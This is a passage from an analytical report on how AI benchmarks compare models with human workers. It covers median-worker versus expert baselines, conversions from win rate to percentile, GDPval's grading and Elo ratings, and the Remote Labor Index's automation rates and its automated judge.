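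A third proposal is the median human after a month's training. This is fairer than the first standard, because most people have never been taught the task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, for example, but could learn to play a passable game. The proposal works well for a support agent, since a month is about enough to learn the products and the refund policy. It fails for a lawyer or a doctor, whom no client or patient would accept after a month's training. Allowing whatever training the job normally requires fixes this, but makes the standard nearly the same as the median worker. For lawyers, the remaining difference is that the median worker is drawn from people who got into law school and finished, rather than from everyone who might sit through it.

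Both the human and the AI should also get training. Neither a new employee nor a model starts out knowing a particular company's procedures, so if the human gets a month with the manuals, the AI should get the manuals too.

The median worker is the natural standard for the claim that AI can do most paid computer work as well as a typical worker, because this is roughly the person whose work the AI would take over. The expert is a stricter standard than the claim requires. But the best-known studies of paid work recruited experienced professionals, so their results need converting to the median-worker standard.

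### What a win rate against experts says about the median worker

Suppose judges compare an AI's work with an expert's and pick the better one. To turn the AI's win rate into a position among ordinary workers, put the quality of work in an occupation on a scale. The median worker is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so about two thirds of workers fall between −1 and 1. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that experts average 1 with the same spread as workers in general. Then:

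Win rate = Φ((*a* − *d*) / √(*s*² + *v*²))

Here *a* is the AI's average quality and *v* is the spread of its work, while *d* is the experts' average quality and *s* is their spread. Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*.

If an AI always works at exactly the median worker's level, *a* and *v* are both 0. It wins only when the expert does worse than a median worker would, which happens Φ(−1) of the time, or 16%. If the AI's output varies as much as the experts' does, *v* is 1 and the win rate rises to Φ(−0.71), or 24%, because the AI sometimes does better than its average when the expert does worse than theirs. An AI that beats experts half the time must be at their average, which is 1 on the scale. Φ(1) is 84%, so this AI is at the 84th percentile of workers.

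An AI could therefore lose more than three quarters of its comparisons with experts and still be as good as the typical person in the job. Winning half of them would put it ahead of five workers in six, even though a 50% win rate sounds like ordinary human performance.

The experts' lead of one standard deviation is only an assumption. Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's experts by experience and career record, and this doesn't translate into a number of standard deviations. The results change quite a lot with the size of the lead:

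| Experts' average lead over the median worker | Win rate of a median-level AI with fixed output | Win rate if its output varies as much as the experts' | Percentile of workers an AI must reach to beat experts half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31% | 36% | 69th |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 24% | 84th |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 7% | 14% | 93rd |

The AI's win rate also depends on how much the experts vary. Careful recruitment probably makes them more alike than workers in general. If their spread were half as large, the fixed median-level AI would win only 2% of the time.

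The calculation also assumes that judges make no errors in assessing quality. Such errors act like extra variation in the AI's work and pull every win rate towards 50%. On GDPval, human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Judging errors may therefore raise a weak AI's win rate, and they would lower the win rate of an AI that is better than the experts.

Ties also complicate the comparison. Suppose judges call a tie whenever two pieces of work are within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. A median-level AI with fixed output then wins 11% of comparisons and ties another 12%, for a win-or-tie rate of 23%. If its output varies as much as the experts' does, the rate is 30%. An AI exactly as good as the average expert, with fixed output, wins 40%, ties 20% and loses 40%, so its win-or-tie rate is 60%. An AI with a win-or-tie rate of 50% is only at the 77th percentile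 of workers, somewhat below the average expert. If each tie counted as half a win, an AI equal to the average expert would score 50%.

A win rate also ignores how badly the AI loses. An employer would notice if the fixed median-level AI turned in something unusable on a tenth of its tasks, but its outright win rate would only drop from 16% to about 14%.

### Who the humans were

The people in these studies range from the general public to veterans of Goldman Sachs. The table lists the main comparison groups and two ordinary examples of how AI researchers recruit people for tests. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used an online panel, and *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, used small groups with different backgrounds.

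| Study | Who the humans were | How many | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the general public, counting only those who completed a level | About 500 | Median adult, or somewhat above |
| Burnell and colleagues (proposal) | Representative adults with at least upper secondary education | "A large sample" | Slightly above the median adult |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A "well-educated adult" | A description | Well above the median adult |
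| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Pre-qualified fact checkers from the online panel Prolific | 424 | Adult with some practice |
| *AwarenessBench* | High-school students, PhD students and IT engineers | 12 of each | Three different groups |
| Kwa and colleagues | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals with about 5 years' experience | Over 800 attempts | Skilled professional new to the project |
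| GDPval | Professionals with at least 4 and on average 14 years' experience | One professional's work for each of 1,320 tasks | Domain expert |
| Remote Labor Index | Upwork freelancers with an average of 89 earlier jobs | 358 recruited | Experienced freelancer |

The professionals in GDPval are, by design, well above the median worker in their fields. Patwardhan and colleagues asked for a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and put applicants through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

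The standard used by the Remote Labor Index is harder to classify. On Upwork, its freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours, a little over a year of full-time work, and earned an average of $23,364. That comes to about $10 an hour, which doesn't suggest an elite group, although many of them live in cheaper countries or have other work, and the two averages may not cover the same jobs. The freelancers also chose which past projects to offer the researchers. They probably left out their failures, which would make the deliverables better than their average work.

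None of these groups is a random sample of the people in an occupation, so none of the studies measures the median worker directly. Researchers at MIT instead asked raters to judge AI output against an average worker. This removes the need to recruit average workers but relies on the raters' idea of average.

### What a sound human baseline needs

Most reports on AI benchmarks give few details about the people tested, if any were. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how long people had to answer.

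Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemistry and biology, a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what tools and pay they got, how much time they were allowed and how much they used. Each of these details can change the result. If there is no baseline, the developer should explain why one wasn't feasible.

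The effect of sample size is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a researcher tests 12 randomly chosen workers and takes their average as the typical level. On the scale above, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 0.64 standard deviations, so that average could fall anywhere from the 26th to the 74th percentile of workers. With 100 workers, the range shrinks to between the 42nd and the 58th. With groups of 12, *AwarenessBench* can show a large gap between students and engineers but can't place an AI precisely among engineers. GDPval has the same limitation for single occupations because it has only five public tasks for each, though an average over all 220 public tasks is reasonably stable.

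A larger sample doesn't help if it is drawn from the wrong population, and a thousand volunteers from an online panel are not a sample of paralegals. To estimate the median paralegal's performance, researchers would have to recruit through employers or professional registers and include paralegals with mediocre records, who are the least likely to volunteer.

Pay affects how hard people try. Participants in *AwarenessBench* got $70 for a test of up to five hours, or as little as $14 an hour. That would be acceptable to a student but not very motivating for an American IT engineer.

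Bonuses can also distort measurements of human performance, as happened at METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks so that they could describe an AI by the length of the tasks it completes half the time. They paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so contractors could earn more by guessing or giving up early on a hard task and moving on. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Measured in the same way as the AI systems, the humans managed tasks of about an hour and a half, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours on each. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low.

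The estimates of how long each task takes use only successful attempts. This makes sense if people failed because they got bored, since AI doesn't have that problem. But the quickest people are the most likely to finish, so dropping the failures also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. An AI that completes such a task then gets too little credit. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar problem, since players who got stuck don't affect its baseline. A baseline for paid work should report failures separately, because employers have to deal with the consequences.

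Researchers also have to decide which tools the humans may use. The participants on Prolific could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, so their scores don't measure how well people do unaided. In one part of METR's study the professionals also had AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. Morris and colleagues suggest the right choice depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

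By the same reasoning, the realistic alternative to an AI bookkeeper in 2026 is a bookkeeper who uses AI. This comparison is demanding because an assisted worker can always hand in the AI's answer unchanged when it looks good, so the AI wins only if the human makes its work worse. It's a fair test of whether a company still gains anything from employing the person. To find out whether the AI can do what workers did before AI, researchers need to compare it with unaided workers. They could test both groups and publish both results.

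Time limits matter because people with more time can check their work. The Prolific participants were paid £15 an hour and spent about three minutes per question on average. That may be plenty of time to check a simple fact, but a GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

Knowledge of the workplace may matter as much as skill. METR gave contractors a few real problems from its own software and compared them with the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI models from 2024 on the same problems, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would. The test covered only five issues and used old models, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

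It also shows a weakness in the rule that humans and AI should work under the same conditions. If both get only a written brief, the human is in effect a temp on the first day, but most paid work is done by people who have been in the job for a while. That baseline is suitable for a company thinking of replacing a temp. If the company wants to replace someone who has kept its books for six years, the baseline should be that person, with their knowledge of the firm, and the AI should have the firm's files and emails from those six years.

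## GDPval: AI deliverables compared with those of experienced professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is probably the best-known comparison of AI with experienced professionals. For every task, a professional and an AI each produce a finished piece of work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same occupation then judge the two without knowing which is which.

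### From a professional's request to a verdict

The professionals described in the previous section, who average 14 years in the job, wrote the tasks. OpenAI accepted about one in ten applicants. Each writer first completed a practice task with feedback from an experienced reviewer. The writer then wrote a request based on past work, attached any reference files needed to carry it out, and supplied a finished deliverable. About two thirds of the tasks have at least one reference file.

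An AI model then flagged possible problems in each task, though the writer could overrule it. A generalist checked that the task followed the project's rules, and a reviewer from the same occupation checked that it resembled real work and that a colleague could complete it with the information supplied. Another expert then sent it back for revision until it met the standard. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. OpenAI released the requests and files for 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and the scores in the paper come from those 220.

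Patwardhan and colleagues give seven hours as the average time per task, but their detailed statistics for the full set show a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of four. A few very long tasks, including one of 605 hours, raise the mean. The task writers estimated these times, and reviewers corrected the estimates.

The AI gets the same request and files and produces its version in one go. In the original study, each model attempted every task three times and three professionals graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A grader sees the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, and judges whether the AI's work is better than the human's, as good, or worse. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

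The comparison gives the human professionals one clear advantage. Each professional wrote the request as well as the deliverable, so they knew what was wanted, while the AI had to infer it from the text alone. However, the professionals did not risk losing a client if their work was poor. According to a later version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour, more in some occupations, and occasionally offered bonuses for completing more work. Some of the human deliverables may therefore be less careful than what the same people would send to a customer.

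### A stage plot for a touring band

One public task, reproduced on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, is for an audio technician who works with a touring band of five. The band's management needs a stage plot, a diagram each venue uses to set up before the band arrives.

The request describes what each musician needs. The two main singers wear in-ear monitors, so the signal from each of their microphones must be split between their earpieces and the venue's main mixing desk. They also want to hear their voices from wedges, the floor loudspeakers that face the performers. The drummer sings too, but has no earpiece and needs a wedge at about ten o'clock that also carries both singers' voices. The guitarist doesn't sing and wants to hear the guitar through a wedge. The bass player wants a microphone for talking to the audience and a wedge with a little extra bass. The bass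 player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, and each needs a small box to connect it to the desk.

The deliverable is a one-page landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom. It must show the amplifiers, connection boxes, splits, microphones, drums and wedges as icons, and label each player's microphone and wedge. Numbered lists of inputs and outputs go side by side at the top, with the wedges numbered counterclockwise from stage right. Other instrument and drum microphones can be left to the venue.

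Anyone with some knowledge of the trade can easily check much of this. Stage right is the performers' right, so it belongs on the left of this page, and someone who draws it on the right will put most of the band in the wrong place. The request also puts the drum kit "center down stage". Downstage normally means near the audience, where the singers stand, so this is probably a slip that a technician would notice. OpenAI relies on its graders to judge whether the finished page is clear enough for a stagehand in a hurry.

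### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

The earliest model in the study, GPT-4o from spring 2024, won 12.5% of its comparisons. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, won 39.0%. Graders rated the work of the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The first version of the paper described this as just over half, and the later version corrected it to just under half.

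Brand and Burnham reported 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026. The latest official scores found for this report are in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026).

| Model | Reported | Wins | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.5% | |
| o3 | September 2025 | 35.2% | |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 39.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (highest effort setting) | February 2026 | 50% | 71% |
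| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 60% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | April 2026 | | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | | 84.9% |

The best reported score rose from 48% to 85% in seven months. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra did not include a comparable score.

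People usually add wins and ties because some tasks leave little room to do better than a competent human. If a customer wants a correct price quotation and both versions are correct, a tie is the best the AI can get. Brand and Burnham prefer the sum for this reason, and it also fits a claim that AI can do the work as well as people. But adding ties hides some differences between models. GPT-5.2 Pro led GPT-5.2 by ten points in wins but by only three in wins and ties combined.

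The small gaps among the April scores don't mean much. If OpenAI still used the 220 public tasks, sampling error alone could move a score near 85% by roughly five points either way. Sampling error may be why GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

### How far the graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement between two professionals grading the same sample averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both had tossed coins.

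A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose one deliverable in every pair really is better, and each grader independently picks the wrong one with probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

An agreement of 71% gives an *e* of about 18%. An AI whose work was always better than the expert's would therefore score 82%, and one whose work was always worse would still score 18%. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't help, because averaging them doesn't change the error rate.

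This calculation is too simple, since graders surely make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Still, it suggests that part of the gap between GPT-5.5's 85% and a perfect score comes from disagreement among graders, and that GPT-4o's wins are weak evidence that it ever did better than an expert.

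OpenAI also built an automated grader, an AI model that compares two deliverables using a rubric. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. Since coin tosses would score 50%, the grader was 16 points above chance and the professionals were 21. The grader is built on GPT-5, and it agreed with people less often about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own output. The grader can't handle 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they need internet access or a programming language it can't run. OpenAI offers it as a cheap approximation of human grading and still recommends human graders.

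### Why models lost

The graders explained their choices in writing, and OpenAI used a model to sort the explanations. Failure to follow instructions was the most common reason that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 lost. Gemini left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of all samples, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5's formatting was worse than Claude's, with broken layouts in 5.1% of samples against 2.6%.

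Graders cited factual errors as a reason for their judgment in only 2% to 3% of each model's samples. The other samples may also contain errors, because graders may not have cited every error they noticed, and a grader who spends an hour or two on work that took someone else a day will miss some.

Many of GPT-5's losses were to better work rather than the result of a useless answer. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate a sample of them:

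- A little under half were acceptable, although the human's version was stronger.
- In 23%, the new graders disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the AI's version.
- About 29% were bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ones, about 3%, included things like a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer.

GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If all the work that won or tied was fit for use, at most about 18% of its deliverables were unfit, and fewer than 2% were catastrophic. An employer could then have used about four in five as they were, twice the share that beat an expert. But a firm that sends out hundreds of documents a week would have to find the catastrophic ones before sending them.

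Some of the failures were easy to fix. GPT-5 had been putting stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs, so OpenAI added a prompt telling it to turn its files into images and look at them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared, but serious formatting errors in slides fell only from 86% to 64%. The prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, and letting the model reason for longer raised it by up to six.

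The strongest models of 2025 came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model had low win rates in other sectors. Results varied by occupation too, but each occupation has only five public tasks, so one task can move its score by up to 20 points. Claude did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Models generally did best on tasks of under two hours.

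### GDPval-AA and its Elo ratings

Human grading is slow and expensive, so most GDPval results for new models now come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It gives each model the 220 public tasks in the same scaffold, with a code sandbox, web access and up to 250 turns (a turn is one message from the model plus any tool calls). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removes the models' names from two submissions for the same task and has an AI judge pick the better one. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5.

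The results go into an Elo rating, a system originally designed for chess. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected score of the first against the second, with a tie as half a win, is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

The current leaderboard sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, so it should score about 82% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856. Both trail the leader by well under the margin of error of about 26 points. No OpenAI model is in the top 15.

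Each comparison behind these ratings is between two models, so the ratings can't show whether any model performs as well as people do. The leaderboard could look the same whether all the models were worse than a competent clerk or all were better.

The first version of GDPval-AA used no human work, as Brand and Burnham pointed out. The second, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in June 2026, for a while included human performance as a reference point, set at 1000. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* lists launch ratings of 1818 for Claude Fable 5 and 1531 for GPT-5.5. By the rating formula, GPT-5.5 should score about 96% against the professionals, but OpenAI's figure was 85%, even with ties counted as wins.

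The two tests used different scaffolds, so their figures need not match. AI judges may also rate AI work higher than professionals do. Elo adds another source of error because it infers some comparisons from others. If model A beats model B 80% of the time, and B beats people 80% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats people 94% of the time, even if no one has compared A with people directly. The human-anchored ratings therefore agree with OpenAI's finding that the best models were ahead of the professionals, but they don't reliably measure by how much.

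A model can be more capable overall than its predecessor and still do slightly worse at the kind of work GDPval-AA tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to an expected score of 44% against the older model. Astra took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. On the firm's test of longer office projects, Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse. It may have spent less effort on polishing its files.

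### What a high score leaves open

Polish probably affects GDPval results. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original study and stood out for its layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and doing calculations. Brand and Burnham say it's unclear what OpenAI did to make graders think like a paying customer rather than react to appearances. Appearance deserves some credit, since a client who pays for slides doesn't want overlapping text. But rewarding it becomes a problem when a good-looking report contains a mistake that the grader doesn't have time to find.

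Hindsight is a smaller problem. More than half of the tasks involve web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of all tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now write after looking up what happened. But even if GPT-5.5 won all of these tasks only because of hindsight, removing that advantage would lower its score only from 85% to about 80%.

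Training on similar tasks could matter more. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its performance on GDPval could improve, and that it did. The improvement should carry over to real office work if the model learned to check spreadsheets and follow long instructions, but it may not if the model learned what GDPval's graders like. The published scores don't show how much either kind of learning contributed to the later rise in scores.

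GDPval's greatest limitation is that its requests specify what the AI should do. Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested vaguer requests, cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. The test used an earlier version of the task set, so the size of the drop can't be compared with the main results, and the drop may well be smaller for newer models.

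OpenAI says in its announcement that the benchmark doesn't cover work that goes through several drafts, such as a brief revised after a client's comments. It adds that a lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write, and that "most jobs are more than just a collection of tasks". The paper warns against using the results for premature claims about job replacement or for decisions about hiring and firing.

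### From experts to the median worker

An AI that matched GDPval's professionals would be ahead of most people in those jobs on this kind of task. The conversion in the previous section can be used to estimate roughly how far ahead. If the experts lead the median worker by between half and one and a half standard deviations, and ties work as assumed in that section, Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% puts it between the 58th and 88th percentiles of workers, and GPT-5.5's 84.9% puts it between the 90th and 99th.

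These percentiles shouldn't be taken too literally. Ignoring ties, the same method puts GPT-4o at about the 44th percentile if experts are one standard deviation better than the typical professional. But few employers in 2024 would have accepted its unedited files as nearly equal to a typical professional's, and graders' mistakes probably account for many of its wins. For GPT-5.5, such mistakes make the percentile too low.

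Averaged across GDPval's 44 occupations, the best models of spring 2026 were probably better than the median worker at well-specified tasks that end in a document or file. This is strong evidence for part of the claim that AI can do paid computer work, although the average doesn't show that the models were better in every occupation.

GDPval also provides little evidence about reliability. A typical worker sometimes hands in unusable work too, and an employer would want to know whether the AI does so more often. GDPval can't be used to compare the two because Patwardhan and colleagues published severity ratings only for GPT-5's losses, not for the human deliverables.

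## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects, judged as a client would

GPT-5.5 beat or tied experienced professionals in 84.9% of GDPval's comparisons but completed 6.3% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count a tie as a success. They differ in what the AI has to produce and how people judge the work.

Mazeika and colleagues built the index at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 past freelance projects are worth $143,991 in total. Freelancers reported spending a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours on each project. The median price was $200, and the most expensive project cost $22,500. Some of the prices are freelancers' estimates of what it would cost to redo the work.

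Each project has a brief, input files and the deliverable the professional made. The AI gets the brief and the files, with an instruction not to ask questions. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's on a web platform that displays dozens of file formats. They know which version is the AI's, whereas OpenAI tried to hide this from GDPval's graders.

The evaluators judge the AI's work as a reasonable client would. They fail it if it satisfies the brief less well than the professional's work, or if it is so much worse that the client wouldn't accept it. Otherwise they pass it, and note whether it is better than the professional's overall. A majority of three evaluators decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

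An evaluation takes 11 minutes on average, and evaluators stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. They can't fail the AI for a small flaw that the freelancer's work also has, such as a minor omission.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. This is weak evidence of reliable grading, because almost everything failed at launch, and two people who each approved a random 3% of the deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence. The team re-examined every deliverable that had passed, and two members regraded a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no wrongful rejections. With a sample that small, though, evaluators could still have been wrongly rejecting up to 5.8% of the work, more than twice the best score at launch.

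### A flat with a new bathroom

One client wanted to redesign a bathroom and rearrange the furniture in a flat. The AI gets a scan of the floor plan from the official property register, photographs of the bathroom, and extra measurements.

The client wanted three bathroom designs, with a wall-hung toilet in a fixed position. Each design needed at least three realistic pictures, a sheet of materials and the 3D model used to make the pictures. The client also wanted a clean redrawing of the original floor plan and six furniture layouts. The best layout needed separate plans for lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. That makes around thirty files, all of which have to be consistent with one another. The register uses metric units, but the client wanted the furniture layouts in feet and inches.

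The Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, shows how three newer models handled this project. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model had malformed shapes and no textures. The client couldn't have used the picture to see the room from another angle or try different tiles.

Claude Fable 5 drew the most accurate floor plan of the three and built the most detailed 3D model, but the Center still thought no client would accept the result as finished work. In another project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, a long oval with pointed ends. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier AIs, but the Center thought a client would not accept it because the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, a flaw that is easy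 to miss in a small picture.

The automation rate gives no credit for such near misses. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate Elo ratings, based on evaluators' decisions about which of two AI deliverables is closer to acceptable. With the professionals set at 1000, Manus, the best agent at launch, was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. Newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones, although nearly all of them failed almost every project.

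Many failures at launch were basic. About 400 evaluations found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. In 15%, the files contradicted each other, such as when a house looked different from one view to the next. Other failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, Halloween advertisements with a discount code, and interactive charts on a web page.

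### From six projects to 99

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, so readers can easily work out how many each model completed.

| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
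| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November figures come from the benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The earlier figures come from the index's developers.

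Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%, a figure that still appears in news coverage such as Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), reports that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 had completed 35 of those 218, or 16.1%, and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22. The current score of 15.8% matches 38 completed projects out of 240, so the evaluators apparently finished the test later and Fable 5 completed three of the remaining 22.

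Small differences in the table could easily be chance. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are five apart. Fable 5.2's lead over the others is far too large to be luck, given a sampling error of about six points either way on its score.

The whole-number pattern also shows that the scores include the ten projects whose files are public. Mazeika and colleagues keep the other 230 private so that developers can't train on them, and say the scores are based on those 230. But 2.5% of 230 is not a whole number, and most of the other percentages don't give whole numbers either. Even if a developer had trained a model on all ten public projects, this would add at most about four points to its score.

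### Better models and a better setup

Both the models and the resources available to them changed between October 2025 and July 2026. At launch, an agent that worked through a desktop had one hour per project by default, and no agent could spend more than $30. The Center for AI Safety now allows 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per token. The agents can also use a powerful graphics processor to render scenes or encode video.

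They also have better tools. Each agent works on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D modelling, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. Anthropic's models run in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the coding agents these companies sell. The Center added a tool that lets the models operate the desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing.

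The most interesting change is a second agent that criticises the first agent's work. Agents tend to overrate their own work. When the first agent judges the work finished, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic accepts the result or the money runs out.

A higher spending limit would probably have helped little without the critic. At launch, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and all of them stopped before reaching the $30 limit, even when they handed in truncated videos. A critic makes the agent keep working, so a larger budget can pay for corrections.

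The Center reports that the critic improved results, but it doesn't give scores with and without the critic, or a score for an older model in the new setup. The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore can't be divided exactly between better models and the new setup. The setup could account for the whole gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, which was ten projects.

Most of the gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is probably due to the model itself. Both models ran in Claude Code with the same applications, time limit and critic, and Fable 5 completed 38 projects while Opus 4.8 completed 20. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center chose both budgets so that most projects would finish within them.

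Some of the progress can't be credited to either the model or the setup alone. When the index launched, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through text commands and two when it controlled a desktop. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that desktop software didn't help a model that couldn't operate it well, though it may help a more skilled model a lot.

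Anthropic's table doesn't include the budgets or scaffolds behind the November scores. If all four models ran under the same conditions, the jump from Fable 5.1's 43 projects to Fable 5.2's 99 is due to the model. Fable 5.2's lower price could have helped a little. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price as $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1, so a fixed budget would buy a quarter more input tokens, which is very unlikely to have more than doubled the score.

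Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks this result alone proves that the model can do important things that were impossible before. Fable 5.2 completed at least 48 projects that Opus 5.5 failed, which mostly supports his view. But the advance may be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, animation and videos with sound, which make up much of the index. Opus 5.5 was still slightly ahead in head-to-head comparisons on Artificial Analysis' test of longer office projects, with a rating of 1800 against 1785.

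### The automated judge

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an AI judge that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold on four older models until the judge approved about 3% of their work, as human evaluators had. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

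| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the newer models' scores by a factor of two to three, but it got the order roughly right. It placed both new models above the older ones, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. The Center concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring how much work AI can do.

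The judge made errors much more often on the newer models' work. It must have approved at least one in nine of the deliverables that people rejected, compared with at most about one in thirty for the older models. Its threshold worked on crude failures, such as a corrupted file or an 8-second video, but not on the newer models' failures, which look more like successes.

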